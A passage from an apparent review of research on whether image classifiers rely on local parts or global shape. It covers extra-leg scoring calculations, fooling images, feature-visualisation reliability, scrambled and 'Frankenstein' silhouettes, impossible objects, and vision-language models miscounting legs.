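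Farahat and colleagues explain this as a compromise. A feature that matches an entire dog in one pose is excellent evidence but rarely occurs. A short edge occurs in every dog and in nearly everything else. A muzzle is common among dogs and uncommon elsewhere, so training favours features of about that size. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The frozen first network may also have limited the result, because it had learned features that were useful when simply averaged. A network trained end to end might make more use of the whole.

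Classes also differed in how much they depended on the arrangement of features. For each ImageNet class that a network had recognised well, the group divided the F1 score after scrambling by the score before. (F1 accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms.) With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected. In the collection of animals, the ratio ranged only from 0.61 to 0.96.

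## Animals with extra legs

A network that can identify an animal from scattered parts, as those of Farahat and colleagues often could, may also identify one with too many parts. Extra legs would be a good test of this, but there appears to be no published experiment that measures how a classifier's confidence changes when legs are added to photographs of animals. The rise in confidence is therefore a prediction from additive scoring, and it depends on a condition that a small calculation shows.

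### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier adds up separate scores for small patches, as a BagNet does, and has only two classes, dog and wolf. It divides a photograph of a dog into a 7-by-7 grid and gives each of the 49 positions a score for each class. The scores for dog add up to 600 and those for wolf to 539, so the average scores, which are the logits, are 12.24 and 11. With two classes, the softmax formula becomes

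p_dog = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_dog − z_wolf)))

The logits differ by 1.24, which gives a confidence of about 0.78 that the animal is a dog.

Suppose someone edits an extra pair of legs into the image. The legs cover four positions that previously showed only background and scored zero for both classes. Each position now scores 25 for dog and 15 for wolf. The dog total rises more than the wolf total, so confidence in "dog" rises to 0.89. If the new legs look more like a wolf's and score 35 for wolf, confidence in "dog" falls to 0.61.

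| Picture | Dog total | Wolf total | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | 600 | 539 | 12.24 | 11.00 | 0.78 |
| Extra legs scoring 25 for dog, 15 for wolf | 700 | 599 | 14.29 | 12.22 | 0.89 |
| Extra legs scoring 25 for dog, 35 for wolf | 700 | 679 | 14.29 | 13.86 | 0.61 |

The dog logit is the same in the last two rows, so legs that look like a dog's increase confidence only if they raise the dog logit more than the logits of rival classes.

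When extra legs raise this classifier's confidence, adding more raises it further, until there is no more background to cover. A second extra pair like the one in the middle row would bring confidence to 0.95, and a third would bring it to 0.98.

A network that encoded the arrangement of the legs could become less confident when extra legs are added. If one of its features responded to a six-legged body and lowered the dog logit by 2, adding the first extra pair would reduce its confidence to about 0.52 instead of raising it to 0.89. But ordinary training does little to teach a network this penalty, because the training set contains almost no photographs of six-legged dogs.

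### When extra legs would lower confidence

The background in the example scored zero, which is a simplification. In general, adding legs raises confidence in "dog" if the legs favour dog over wolf by more than the background they cover did. For instance, if snow counts towards "wolf", covering it with legs would raise confidence in "dog" even if the legs favoured neither animal.

With many classes, suppose the edit changes the logit of each class k by Δ_k. The new confidence in class c is

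p_c(new) = p_c × exp(Δ_c) / sum_k [p_k × exp(Δ_k)]

The confidence rises only if exp(Δ_c) is larger than the average of exp(Δ_k) over all classes, weighted by the confidence each class had before the edit. A class that had almost no confidence therefore has little effect on this average, unless the extra legs make its Δ_k very large.

This could make a big difference for dogs on ImageNet, where the closest competing class is usually another breed. In the earlier example, a retriever has logits of 4 for golden retriever, 2 for Labrador and 1 for tabby cat. If each extra leg adds 1 to both retriever logits and nothing to the cat's, the first leg raises confidence in "golden retriever" from 84.4% to 86.7%. But the two retriever logits stay 2 apart, so this confidence can never exceed 88.1%, however many legs the dog has. Confidence in the two breeds combined would approach 100%. An experiment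 could therefore find almost no effect or a clear one, depending on whether the researchers recorded confidence in the breed or in the broader category.

### Taking repeated parts away

The nearest published measurement is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which tested removing repeated parts from pictures instead of adding them. The pictures were artificial, bred so that AlexNet would classify them with high confidence. A program altered pictures at random and kept a new one whenever AlexNet's confidence for some class was higher than for the best picture so far. A small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

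After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 88.11%, although most of the pictures were unrecognisable without knowing the class. They often contained a few features typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control".

Many of the pictures repeated one element. The drawing method tends to repeat things anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand to see if they affected AlexNet's confidence. In many of the pictures, confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. The group concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects.

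This fits the prediction about legs, but the evidence is weak. The program had selected each picture because the network was highly confident about it, so almost any change might have lowered that confidence. Erasing something that was not a copy would have been a useful comparison. The pictures were also partly tailored to one network. When the group tried them on a second version of the network, trained from different random weights, the two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the pictures on average, but both were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%.

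It was unusually hard to evolve pictures that AlexNet classified confidently as dogs or cats. One explanation from Nguyen and colleagues, which matches the retriever calculation, is that softmax requires a picture to score high for Japanese spaniel, for example, and low for Blenheim spaniel, and such a picture is difficult to find. Their other explanation is that AlexNet was trained on so many pictures of dogs and cats that it was harder to fool with those classes.

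The group also argued that a network that had properly learned global structure should be less confident in a picture with, say, many pairs of fox ears. That doesn't follow, because a classifier's confidence is the probability of a class given the picture, not the probability of the picture itself. A six-legged retriever fits "golden retriever" better than any of the other 999 ImageNet labels, so a classifier that detected the extra legs could still be right to give that label with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same distinction later in their paper, suggesting that a model that also estimated how likely a picture is could discount its confidence in the strange ones.

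A network's high confidence doesn't show whether it detected the extra legs. Carter and colleagues found networks that stayed confident with 95% of a picture masked, so a network can be confident without using the whole body.

Giving the network a separate class for malformed animals might not solve the problem, because a network trained on edited photographs of six-legged dogs could learn to detect the editing instead of the legs. Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar when they added 9,000 of their artificial pictures to ImageNet as a 1,001st class. Median confidence fell to 11.7% for new pictures evolved to fool the retrained network. But the network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the new class. People had evolved those pictures on a website that used the same drawing method, so the network had evidently learned what pictures drawn this way look like.

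### Repeated parts in pictures optimised for a class

A related kind of evidence comes from feature visualisation, a method for making a picture that excites one part of a network as strongly as possible. To visualise a whole class c, a program looks for

x* = the picture x with the largest z_c(x)

As in style transfer, the method usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step, but here the goal is to raise the logit. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier pictures made this way in which a fox's ears recur throughout the image.

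Additive scoring would explain the repetition. If the logit is the average of 49 separate patch scores, it is highest when the highest-scoring patch appears at every position. A real picture could only approximate this, because neighbouring patches overlap. A network that relied on arrangement would get its highest logit from fewer parts in the right places.

Researchers disagree about how far such visualisations can be trusted. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a network's visualisations can be unrelated to how it processes photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy and switched the network's behaviour accordingly. They could then make the visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.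 In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. This test is more relevant to the repeated fox ears, because nobody had tampered with the networks that produced them. The group compared the activity that visualisations and photographs caused in each layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a visualisation of a class was about as similar to that for photographs of the same class as to that for photographs of anything else, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, and recommended using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

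They also proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing which pictures excite a unit most and least is not enough to guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new picture, or even of whether that response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so visualisations may still often be informative in practice.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) answered an earlier version of this criticism with a modified method. They optimised the pixels under random rotations, shifts and resizing, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For 11 ImageNet classes, they compared the activity their pictures caused with the average activity for 100 photographs of the same class. In ResNet-18, the mean correlation with that average was 0.54 for the generated pictures, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and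 0.41 for photographs of other classes. The figures for InceptionV1 were similar.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because the method was tuned to the test. Tagade and Rumbelow had tried 125 combinations of rotation, shift and size on one class, goldfish, and kept the one that gave the highest correlation of this kind. A picture crammed with typical parts could also be closer to an average of 100 photographs than any real goldfish is. The chosen settings moved the picture by up to half its width, which may itself encourage repetition, because a picture with only one head loses it when the head is shifted out of the frame.

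Tagade and Rumbelow's better evidence is a prediction they checked on real photographs. The picture for "academic gown" contained a prominent face and the one for "mortarboard" a much fainter one, so they expected ResNet-18 to mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. It correctly classified 92.3% of mortarboard photographs without a face but only 70.5% of those with one. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the method will work in general and that it does not deal with deliberately deceptive circuits.

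The network gave the picture of repeated fox ears a high score, which shows that a network can score a picture highly even when it has far too many parts. A test on photographs is needed to find out whether the same happens when one or two legs are added to an animal in a normal photograph.

### People also accept extra parts

Most people would call a dog with three or five legs a dog, so a classifier that keeps the label is doing what people do. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people treat the number of parts as flexible when they decide what kind of thing a shape is.

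In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, 17 people saw eight invented shapes, one at a time, and drew 12 new members of each shape's category. Other people then sorted a sample of the drawings and put 86% of them in the right category. The drawings usually kept the original's parts in the same order, but the order was shuffled in 17% of the comparisons with enough matching parts to tell. By a rough count, people added a new part in 8% of cases and left one out in 4%.

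Some parts mattered much more than others. When the researchers replaced a drawing's least distinctive part with one from another category, correct sorting fell from 86% to 69%. Replacing the most distinctive part lowered it to 32%, although that part often made up only a small share of the outline. People, too, seem to categorise largely by a few distinctive parts.

Invented shapes are only loosely comparable to dogs, because nobody has firm expectations about how many parts one should have. Someone who calls a six-legged dog a dog can also say that it has two extra legs. It remains unclear whether networks can detect the extra legs too.

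### Which pictures would settle it

If a classifier became more confident after an edit added legs to a dog, it might not be responding to the legs. The edited picture would contain more dog and less background, and the editing might leave visible edges. Either change could raise confidence. Comparison pictures can separate these explanations if they come from the same photographs.

| Comparison picture | What it shares with the extra-leg picture | What an equal rise in confidence would suggest |
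|---|---|---|
| Plain grey patches over the same spots | Less background | The hidden background had counted against "dog" |
| Patches of flank fur over the same spots | Less background, more fur | Fur is enough, without paws or joints |
| The same dog, slightly larger, with four legs | About as many dog pixels | More dog is enough, without extra parts |
| The extra legs on the grass, detached from the body | The same legs | Attachment to the body makes no difference |
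| The dog's own legs, cut out and pasted back in place | Pasted edges | The editing caused the rise |

If scoring is additive, the extra legs should raise confidence more than grey patches or pasted edges do, and by about the same amount whether they are attached to the animal or lying detached on the grass. A clear difference between attached and detached legs would be evidence against a purely additive account. Adding legs from a wolf or a horse would test the other part of the prediction, that confidence should fall when the new parts favour a rival class.

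The researchers would also need to record the logits, because many ordinary photographs already get a confidence close to 100%. That confidence can hardly rise, but the gap between the logits can still grow. One striking picture would prove little either way, so the comparison should cover many dogs and several positions for the legs.

Even a clean result would show only how the extra legs affect the network's score for "dog". The network could encode that a dog has six legs in its internal numbers but give this no weight in the score, because none of the labels it learned depended on it. To test this, researchers could freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its internal numbers to separate six-legged dogs from four-legged ones. Both groups of images would need the same amount of background, or the simple classifier could use that difference to separate them.

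### Objects that could not exist

Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, which tested whether networks can detect that the parts of an object do not fit together. They used 40 line drawings of solid, block-like objects and 40 impossible versions, each made with a single change. Like the Penrose triangle, whose corners each look normal but cannot join up, the altered objects could not exist in three dimensions. The two sets had almost the same numbers of lines and corners, so no small region should have been enough to tell them apart.

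After six practice drawings, 24 people judged 86.7% of the objects correctly. Six convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were then trained on the same task. Each was trained once from random weights and once from weights learned on ImageNet, with only the final layers changing in the second case. The best network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, scored 67.7% on new drawings, compared with 50% for guessing.

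Even that result probably overstated the networks' ability, because the impossible objects were slightly smaller and had about 10% more background around them, and maps of which regions had influenced the networks' answers often highlighted the background. When Heinke and colleagues rescaled the drawings to remove most of the difference, the best score fell to 54.5% and the others were between 45.6% and 52.3%. They concluded that these networks, unlike people, do not compute representations of an object's geometry. They connected this with the finding by Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) that networks use local features of shape but are not sensitive to how these are arranged.

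The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Each network learned from only 64 drawings, though random rotations, flips and zooms turned them into 6,400 pictures. The journal's reviewers objected to the small training set, and one suggested training the networks on an equally small set of drawings that differ in some way that does not involve global shape. If the networks could learn that difference, lack of data would not explain their failure. The group replied that no such set could exist because impossibility always depends on global shape, but the reviewer's check did not require impossible objects.

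The training itself seems to have gone wrong. Two of the networks trained from random weights, VGG-11 and VGG-16, scored exactly 50% in all 20 runs, with an average penalty of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A network gets that penalty when it always gives both answers a probability of one half, so these two had apparently learned nothing. The others did poorly on their training drawings too, getting at most 64.2% correct after the rescaling. This suggests the networks might have done better with more data or different training.

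Heinke and colleagues defended the small training set by arguing that people can do the task without training, so training the networks extensively would make the comparison unfair. This is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a network gains a sense of solid form as a by-product of learning to classify photographs. The networks trained on ImageNet did fail that test, at least on line drawings. But the experiment is not a good test of whether such a network could learn to detect bad geometry.

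A six-legged dog is geometrically possible, and a sculptor could easily make one. A viewer has to count the legs or compare the body with those of other dogs to detect that something is wrong.

### Counting the legs of altered animals

When asked how many legs an animal had, vision-language models in 2025 answered very badly if the number was unusual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They discarded unclear pictures by hand, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, each at three sizes. They then asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

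On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right number of legs for 1.01% of the birds and 2.50% of the mammals, or 2.12% of all the animals. These models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures don't measure what current models can do.

All five models had scored 100% on a check with unaltered pictures. This shows they recognised the subjects, but not that they could count legs, since a model can answer "two" for a chicken without counting. Vo and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the wrong answers were those for the normal version, such as four legs for a five-legged dog. Across all seven kinds of picture in their test, which also included logos, flags and chessboards, 75.7% of answers matched the normal version.

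This failure differs from the one that additive scoring predicts. The extra leg raises the additive classifier's score for "dog", whereas the vision-language model gives the same answer as if the leg were not there. The classifier's task is to name the animal, so its label for a five-legged dog is correct, but "four" is a wrong answer to a question about legs. A classifier trained only on photographs and class labels also has not been trained on text saying that dogs have four legs. A vision-language model has seen many such statements in training, so its image encoder might register the fifth leg while its language model answers from what it learned from text.

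Some results support the idea that memory interferes with counting. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, lowered counting accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that familiar surroundings also encouraged the usual answer.

But prior knowledge from text cannot explain all the errors. Vo and colleagues also made grids of dice-like cells in which the number of dots followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have read about these grids, yet they often gave the number that the pattern implied for the irregular cell. Asking whether an animal had four legs, instead of how many it had, did not solve the problem. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned at greater length, and then declined.

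## Silhouettes with the parts rearranged

Rearranging an animal's parts disturbs its global structure without adding any legs. In a photograph, a network may still give the same label because the fur remains. A silhouette has no fur, colour or background, so a network that labels one correctly must be using shape of some kind. If it gives the same label after the silhouette has been cut up and the pieces rearranged, it did not need the original arrangement. By contrast, roughening the outline while leaving every part in place should have little effect on a network that relies on global structure.

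Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) made both edits in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The edits came at the end of five experiments on VGG-19 and AlexNet, and the earlier experiments had led the group to suspect that these networks use only small pieces of an outline.

### Camels with zebra stripes

The group first filled 40 silhouettes (20 of animals and 20 of manufactured objects) with the surface of something else. They gave a camel the stripes of a zebra, a teapot the dimples of a golf ball and an aeroplane the fur of an otter. The texture stopped at the outline, whereas in the style-transfer pictures of Geirhos and colleagues it also covered the background.

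VGG-19's first choice among its 1,000 labels matched the shape in five of the 40 pictures (12.5%) and the texture in four (10%). On the style-transfer pictures, Kim and colleagues found far more matches for texture than for shape when all 1,000 labels were available. Keeping the texture off the background may have made shape matches more likely, although the two studies also used different pictures and networks.

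Animals and manufactured objects gave very different results.

| VGG-19's output | Manufactured objects (20) | Animals (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |
| Shape label among the first five | 7 | 1 |
| Average probability of the shape label | 17.9% | 1.75% |
| Average probability of the texture label | 3.2% | 3.7% |

A later paper from the group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, sums this up by saying that the networks classified by texture when texture and shape conflicted. That roughly fits the results for the animals but not for the manufactured objects. VGG-19 often gave the manufactured objects labels that fitted neither cue. For example, its top three labels for the furry aeroplane were hatchet, nail and hook.

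### Glass figurines and outlines

Next, Baker and colleagues tried photographs of 20 glass figurines. A glass elephant is shaped like an elephant, but its surface looks more like a vase. Neither network's first choice was right for any of the figurines. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site", a polar bear "can opener" and a fox "chain". Its top five labels included the right one for a shark and a grand piano, while AlexNet's never did. The piano may have been luck, since VGG-19 failed on all five other glass pianos the group tried.

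The glass itself might have misled the networks, so the group also tested 40 plain outlines, drawn in black on white. People recognised all of them easily, but again neither network ranked the right label first for any picture, and VGG-19 ranked it in its top five for only two. VGG-19 had "envelope" in its top five for 19 of the outlines, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white paper.

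Outlines are a weak test of global structure, as Baker and colleagues partly acknowledge. A network may fail on outlines, as on the edge drawings of Geirhos and colleagues, simply because they look so unlike photographs.

### Why a network can label some silhouettes

The networks did much better when the group filled the 40 silhouettes from the first experiment with plain black. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of them and AlexNet for 15, close to the figure of about 40% that Kubilius and colleagues had found. When the group reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, the number fell to three.

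So the networks could use shape, and their mistakes suggest what kind. One silhouette showed a bear drawn mostly with straight lines between a few key points. People recognised it, but VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, below the 0.1% that guessing would give. Its first five labels included warplane, stretcher and studio couch, which have straight edges but don't look like a bear overall. AlexNet's first choice for a lion was a goose. VGG-19's first choice for a porcupine was a bald eagle, perhaps because quills and feathers make similar edges.

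Baker and colleagues proposed the local contour feature hypothesis. It holds that a network detects short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer or the bend of a French horn, and uses them to choose a label regardless of how they fit together. That would be enough to recognise any silhouette with a distinctive piece, including those of a few animals, such as the ram with its horn and the flamingo with its legs. Many other animals differ mainly in their proportions, such as the length of the neck compared with the body, which no short stretch of contour can show. This would explain why VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 7 of the 20 animals.

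### Scrambled and jagged silhouettes

To test the hypothesis, the group took six silhouettes that VGG-19 labelled correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by cutting up the object and rearranging the pieces, and another by keeping the object whole but giving it a sawtooth outline. Ten people wrote down what they saw in the scrambled versions, and another ten did the same for the jagged ones.

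| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in first five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The paper's text gives 23% for scrambled silhouettes at one second, but its abstract gives 28%, which is also the average of its results for the six objects.)

VGG-19 misclassified only one scrambled silhouette, the shirt, though "sweatshirt" was among its top five labels. Its labels for the jagged silhouettes included poodle, curly-coated retriever and Scotch terrier, apparently because the sawtooth edges resembled curly fur. One participant described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar. All the participants remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of their categories, a distinction VGG-19 had no label for.

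Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks "have no access to global object shapes", but six pictures and one network are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Scrambling also had some effect on VGG-19: the correct label was on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. The cuts had changed some of the local contours, which may fully explain the difference.

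The paper describes a gap in this kind of argument, which it calls the latency problem. A network may encode shape but not use it, because other cues outweigh it. The scrambled silhouettes show that VGG-19 could recognise objects without the correct arrangement of parts, but it may still have encoded that arrangement. The jagged silhouettes come closer to testing whether it could use overall shape, since that was the only good cue left. But they also contained strong false evidence for curly dogs, which could have outweighed a weak response to the shape of a camel.

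### Retraining on circles and squares

Perhaps ordinary training simply doesn't require a network to use global shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*. They replaced AlexNet's 1,000 labels with two, "circle" and "square", and trained it further on simple outlines. In one version, only the final weights could change, so the network had to rely on features it had learned from photographs. In the other, every weight could change. AlexNet's error rate on new circles and squares was 1.7% in the first version and 1.0% in the second.

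The group then tried eight figures whose parts conflicted with their overall shape. Four were squares whose sides were chains of half-circles, and four were circles made of right-angled corners. AlexNet's answer matched the overall shape for only two of the eight, both small circles with tiny corners. It labelled all four squares "circle". Retraining all of AlexNet's weights did not change any of these answers, and VGG-19 gave the same ones with only its final weights retrained.

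This is expected, because in the training pictures any straight edge or corner was enough to identify a square. Baker and colleagues therefore made a second training set, with circles and squares composed of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars, so that the small pieces no longer identified the shape. After training on this set, AlexNet's answers matched the overall shape for six of the eight test figures, and VGG-19's for four.

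Despite these results, further tests on AlexNet suggested that the networks had not learned global shape. The group took the four figures whose labels had switched and broke them into disconnected fragments. AlexNet gave the same four labels with about the same confidence, and its logits did not differ reliably. When the group built a circle from fewer, larger corners, AlexNet labelled it a square with 84.6% confidence. They concluded that retraining had made the network rely on larger filters, which blur small corners into a smooth curve, and that the network still did not encode how the stretches of curve were arranged.

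In another test the group placed short lines around circles and squares but turned each line at random. AlexNet labelled nearly everything a circle, getting 1,350 of 1,369 circles right but only 59 of 1,369 squares. The paper reports this as 59.3% accuracy, slightly above chance. By its own counts the figure is 51.5%. (The paper gives the total as 2,378 pictures instead of 2,738, which accounts for the difference.)

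The fragment test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it used only four figures and AlexNet had only two labels to choose from. A large piece of a circle is still curved, so "circle" is the better answer even for a viewer who can tell that the circle is in pieces. The circle with larger corners is better evidence, but it is only one picture.

Baker and colleagues also retrained the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on repainted photographs, to test whether its high shape bias came from using global shape. The network labelled almost everything a circle except true squares, rectangles and right-angled triangles. It also called a rhombus and a rectangle with extra corners attached circles. The group found no sign that the network used global shape. But a preference for local contour does not explain these answers either, because both figures consist entirely of straight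 edges and corners.

Their most striking example is a dog made of a few tilted rectangles, which people recognise from the arrangement alone. AlexNet gave 32 other labels a higher probability than any of its 120 dog breeds. In a random ranking, the best-placed breed would come about eighth on average.

### Frankenstein animals

Cutting an object into several pieces and scrambling them inevitably changes some of its contours at the cuts. Nicholas Baker and James Elder used a neater edit in a 2022 study in *iScience*. The altered silhouettes were called "Frankensteins", according to *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), a press release from Elder's university, York. The edit flips the top half of a silhouette from left to right and rejoins it to the bottom half, as Jarvers and Neumann (2023) explain in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*. A dog seen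 from the side ends up with its head above its hind legs, but nearly all of its outline is preserved, some of it in mirror image.

People were worse at recognising Frankensteins than intact silhouettes, but the networks did equally well on both. Baker and Elder also cut silhouettes in half and moved the halves apart. People and networks both did worse on these than on intact silhouettes, which fits the local account because the cut adds a long horizontal edge.

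They also turned the silhouettes upside down, which made them harder for both people and networks. People's performance dropped less for the Frankensteins than for the intact animals, while the networks again showed no difference between the two. Jarvers and Neumann take the human result as a sign that people process an upright animal as a whole, and that rearranging its parts already disrupts this processing before the figure is turned over.

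The result was the same for several kinds of network, including vision transformers, the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, and CORnet, which imitates the primate visual system by passing signals through some layers repeatedly. The finding therefore doesn't depend on VGG-19, an old design, or on six hand-picked silhouettes. York University said in its release that the difference from human vision "could be dangerous in real-world AI applications". Silhouettes are poor evidence for that, since a camera in the street also captures texture, colour and background.

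### The objection from unfamiliar pictures

All these networks were trained on photographs, with almost no silhouettes among them. Jarvers and Neumann point out that a network might use both local and global shape to classify photographs but transfer only its local features to silhouettes. To rule this out, researchers would have to disrupt global shape in photographs like those the network was trained on.

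The 2018 study contains good evidence that unfamiliarity matters. VGG-19 recognised 20 of the 40 silhouettes when they were black on white, but only 9 when they were red on white and 7 when they were white on black, even though the outlines and the arrangement of the parts stayed the same. It may have recognised more of the black figures because they resemble photographs taken against the light. When the cannon was red, the network's first five labels included "fire engine" but not "cannon".

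*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* gives another reason for caution. A closed outline can be described as a sum of waves running around it, where long waves give the overall form and short waves give the small bumps. The researchers simplified animal silhouettes in two ways and asked 68 people and three networks to sort them into nine categories. One method deleted the short waves, leaving a smooth blob. The other kept the short waves at their original strength but shifted them at random around the outline, so the animal was about as bumpy as before but the bumps were in the wrong places.

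People did slightly worse with the misplaced bumps than with the smooth outlines. The networks, a ResNet-50 and two transformers, did significantly better. The smooth outlines may have caused some of the networks' errors. If so, some of the trouble networks have with altered silhouettes comes from odd-looking edges and is only weak evidence about their use of global shape. Alternatively, the networks may treat bumpiness itself as evidence for an animal, wherever the bumps are.

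The objection is strong against the outlines, the glass figurines and the jagged silhouettes, which look strange for reasons unrelated to arrangement. It is much weaker against the Frankensteins, because an intact silhouette is about as unfamiliar as a Frankenstein and the networks could label a fair number of both. If they had been using the arrangement to label the intact ones, disturbing it should have lowered their accuracy. They may still use arrangement to some extent in photographs. The coarser shuffle of Burgert and colleagues lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy somewhat, though the seams may have caused the drop.

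### Weak traces of global shape inside networks

Jarvers and Neumann also tested whether the layers before the output represent global shape. They took 685 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which people have marked the exact area of each object, and turned each one into a silhouette, a Frankenstein and a silhouette with a rough edge. They ran all of these through eight networks and compared the responses using representational similarity analysis.

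The method starts with a table of distances for each layer:

D_ij = distance between the layer's outputs for pictures i and j

One table lists the distances between pairs of photographs, and another lists the distances between, for example, rough-edged silhouettes of the same objects. The researchers check whether the pairs rank in the same order in both tables. Suppose two dogs are 2 apart in the photographs, and their distances from a truck are 7 and 9. If the corresponding distances for the silhouettes are 1, 4 and 5, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1. If they are 5, 4 and 1, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. A rough edge disrupts the local contour but preserves the overall shape, so a positive correlation suggests that the layer encodes something about global shape that also matters for photographs.

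Plain feed-forward convolutional networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, did not combine shape across the whole object. Networks with residual ("shortcut") connections, such as ResNet-50, or recurrent connections, such as CORnet, showed a weak selectivity for global shape that appeared in their middle layers and faded towards the output. ResNet-50 could therefore encode a little about the whole silhouette and still give a Frankenstein silhouette the same label as the original.

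A rough-edged silhouette covers nearly the same pixels as the intact object, and other studies have found that early layers respond largely to such overlap. But overlap cannot easily explain why the kinds of network differ, since all of them received the same pictures. The comparison also does not show that the connections cause the difference, because the networks differ in depth and other details too.

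Other studies in Jarvers and Neumann's review give mixed results. Singer and colleagues (2022) compared photographs with careful line drawings and rough sketches of the same objects. In the networks' convolutional layers, the drawings had more in common with the photographs, which had the same contours. In the final layers, they had more in common with the sketches, which shared only their white background and lack of surface detail. Shape information was therefore present but lost its influence by the final layers, although further training on sketches could prevent this. Malhotra and colleagues (2022) altered artificial shapes by changing the relations between their parts or by moving parts while keeping those relations the same. The networks' internal numbers were not especially sensitive to changed relations unless the networks had been trained to classify that change.

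### Joining contours and finding the object

Representing a whole outline requires at least connecting its pieces, which psychologists call contour integration. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested this in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using pictures from 12 everyday categories such as bananas and shovels. They broke the contours into disconnected fragments. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate when the outlines were badly broken up, while most models were near chance.

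Ordinary training seems to be part of the reason. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not integrate contours as people do, but could learn to with further training. This shows that feed-forward networks can learn to relate edges that are some way apart. Baker and colleagues suspected in 2018 that even training designed for the purpose would not get a convolutional network to classify by global shape alone. Doshi's result doesn't refute them, because joining aligned edges into a line is only a first step towards representing where a dog's head belongs.

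Baker and colleagues had also argued that networks do not distinguish an object's boundary from any other edge, since they have no obvious way to mark which side of the edge is the object. This may not hold for some newer models. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers) to separate objects from their backgrounds, then applied them without further training to artificial pictures that had no helpful texture and no recognisable objects. In most of the transformers tested, the internal numbers reflected two cues that people use, namely that an object tends to be surrounded by its background and tends to bulge outwards. However, a model can separate an animal from its background without encoding how many legs the animal has.

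### Shading and solid form

Silhouettes leave out everything inside the outline, including the shading that makes an object look solid. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026). They used digital three-dimensional models to make 120,000 pictures of objects covered in the wrong texture and seen from many angles. Some pictures had shading and attached shadows, the dark areas where a surface turns away from the light. The others showed shape only through the outer contour. People and several networks classified the objects by shape and, separately, by texture.

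People were much better than every network at naming the shape, but the gap and the networks' bias towards texture were both smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows. Tests that use only the outer contour, including all the silhouette experiments, therefore make networks look worse at shape than they are on pictures with more depth.

Shading helped people mainly with objects seen from unusual angles, such as a chair from below, where the outline can be hard to interpret. It helped the networks most with the usual views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, much like texture. This difference does suggest that people and networks process shading differently, but there may be a simpler explanation for the networks' result, since a shaded object in its usual pose looks more like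 a training photograph.

Networks can recover three-dimensional shape when their training depends on it. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa report that networks matched human accuracy on an established test of three-dimensional perception without any training on the test. The networks had learned to predict, from several images of the same scene taken from different positions, where the camera had been and how far away things were. They were trained on a spatial task, whereas the networks that gave Frankensteins the same labels as intact animals had been trained to produce class labels, and a dog's label is the same whichever way its head is facing.

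## Where the preference for texture comes from, and what changing it achieves

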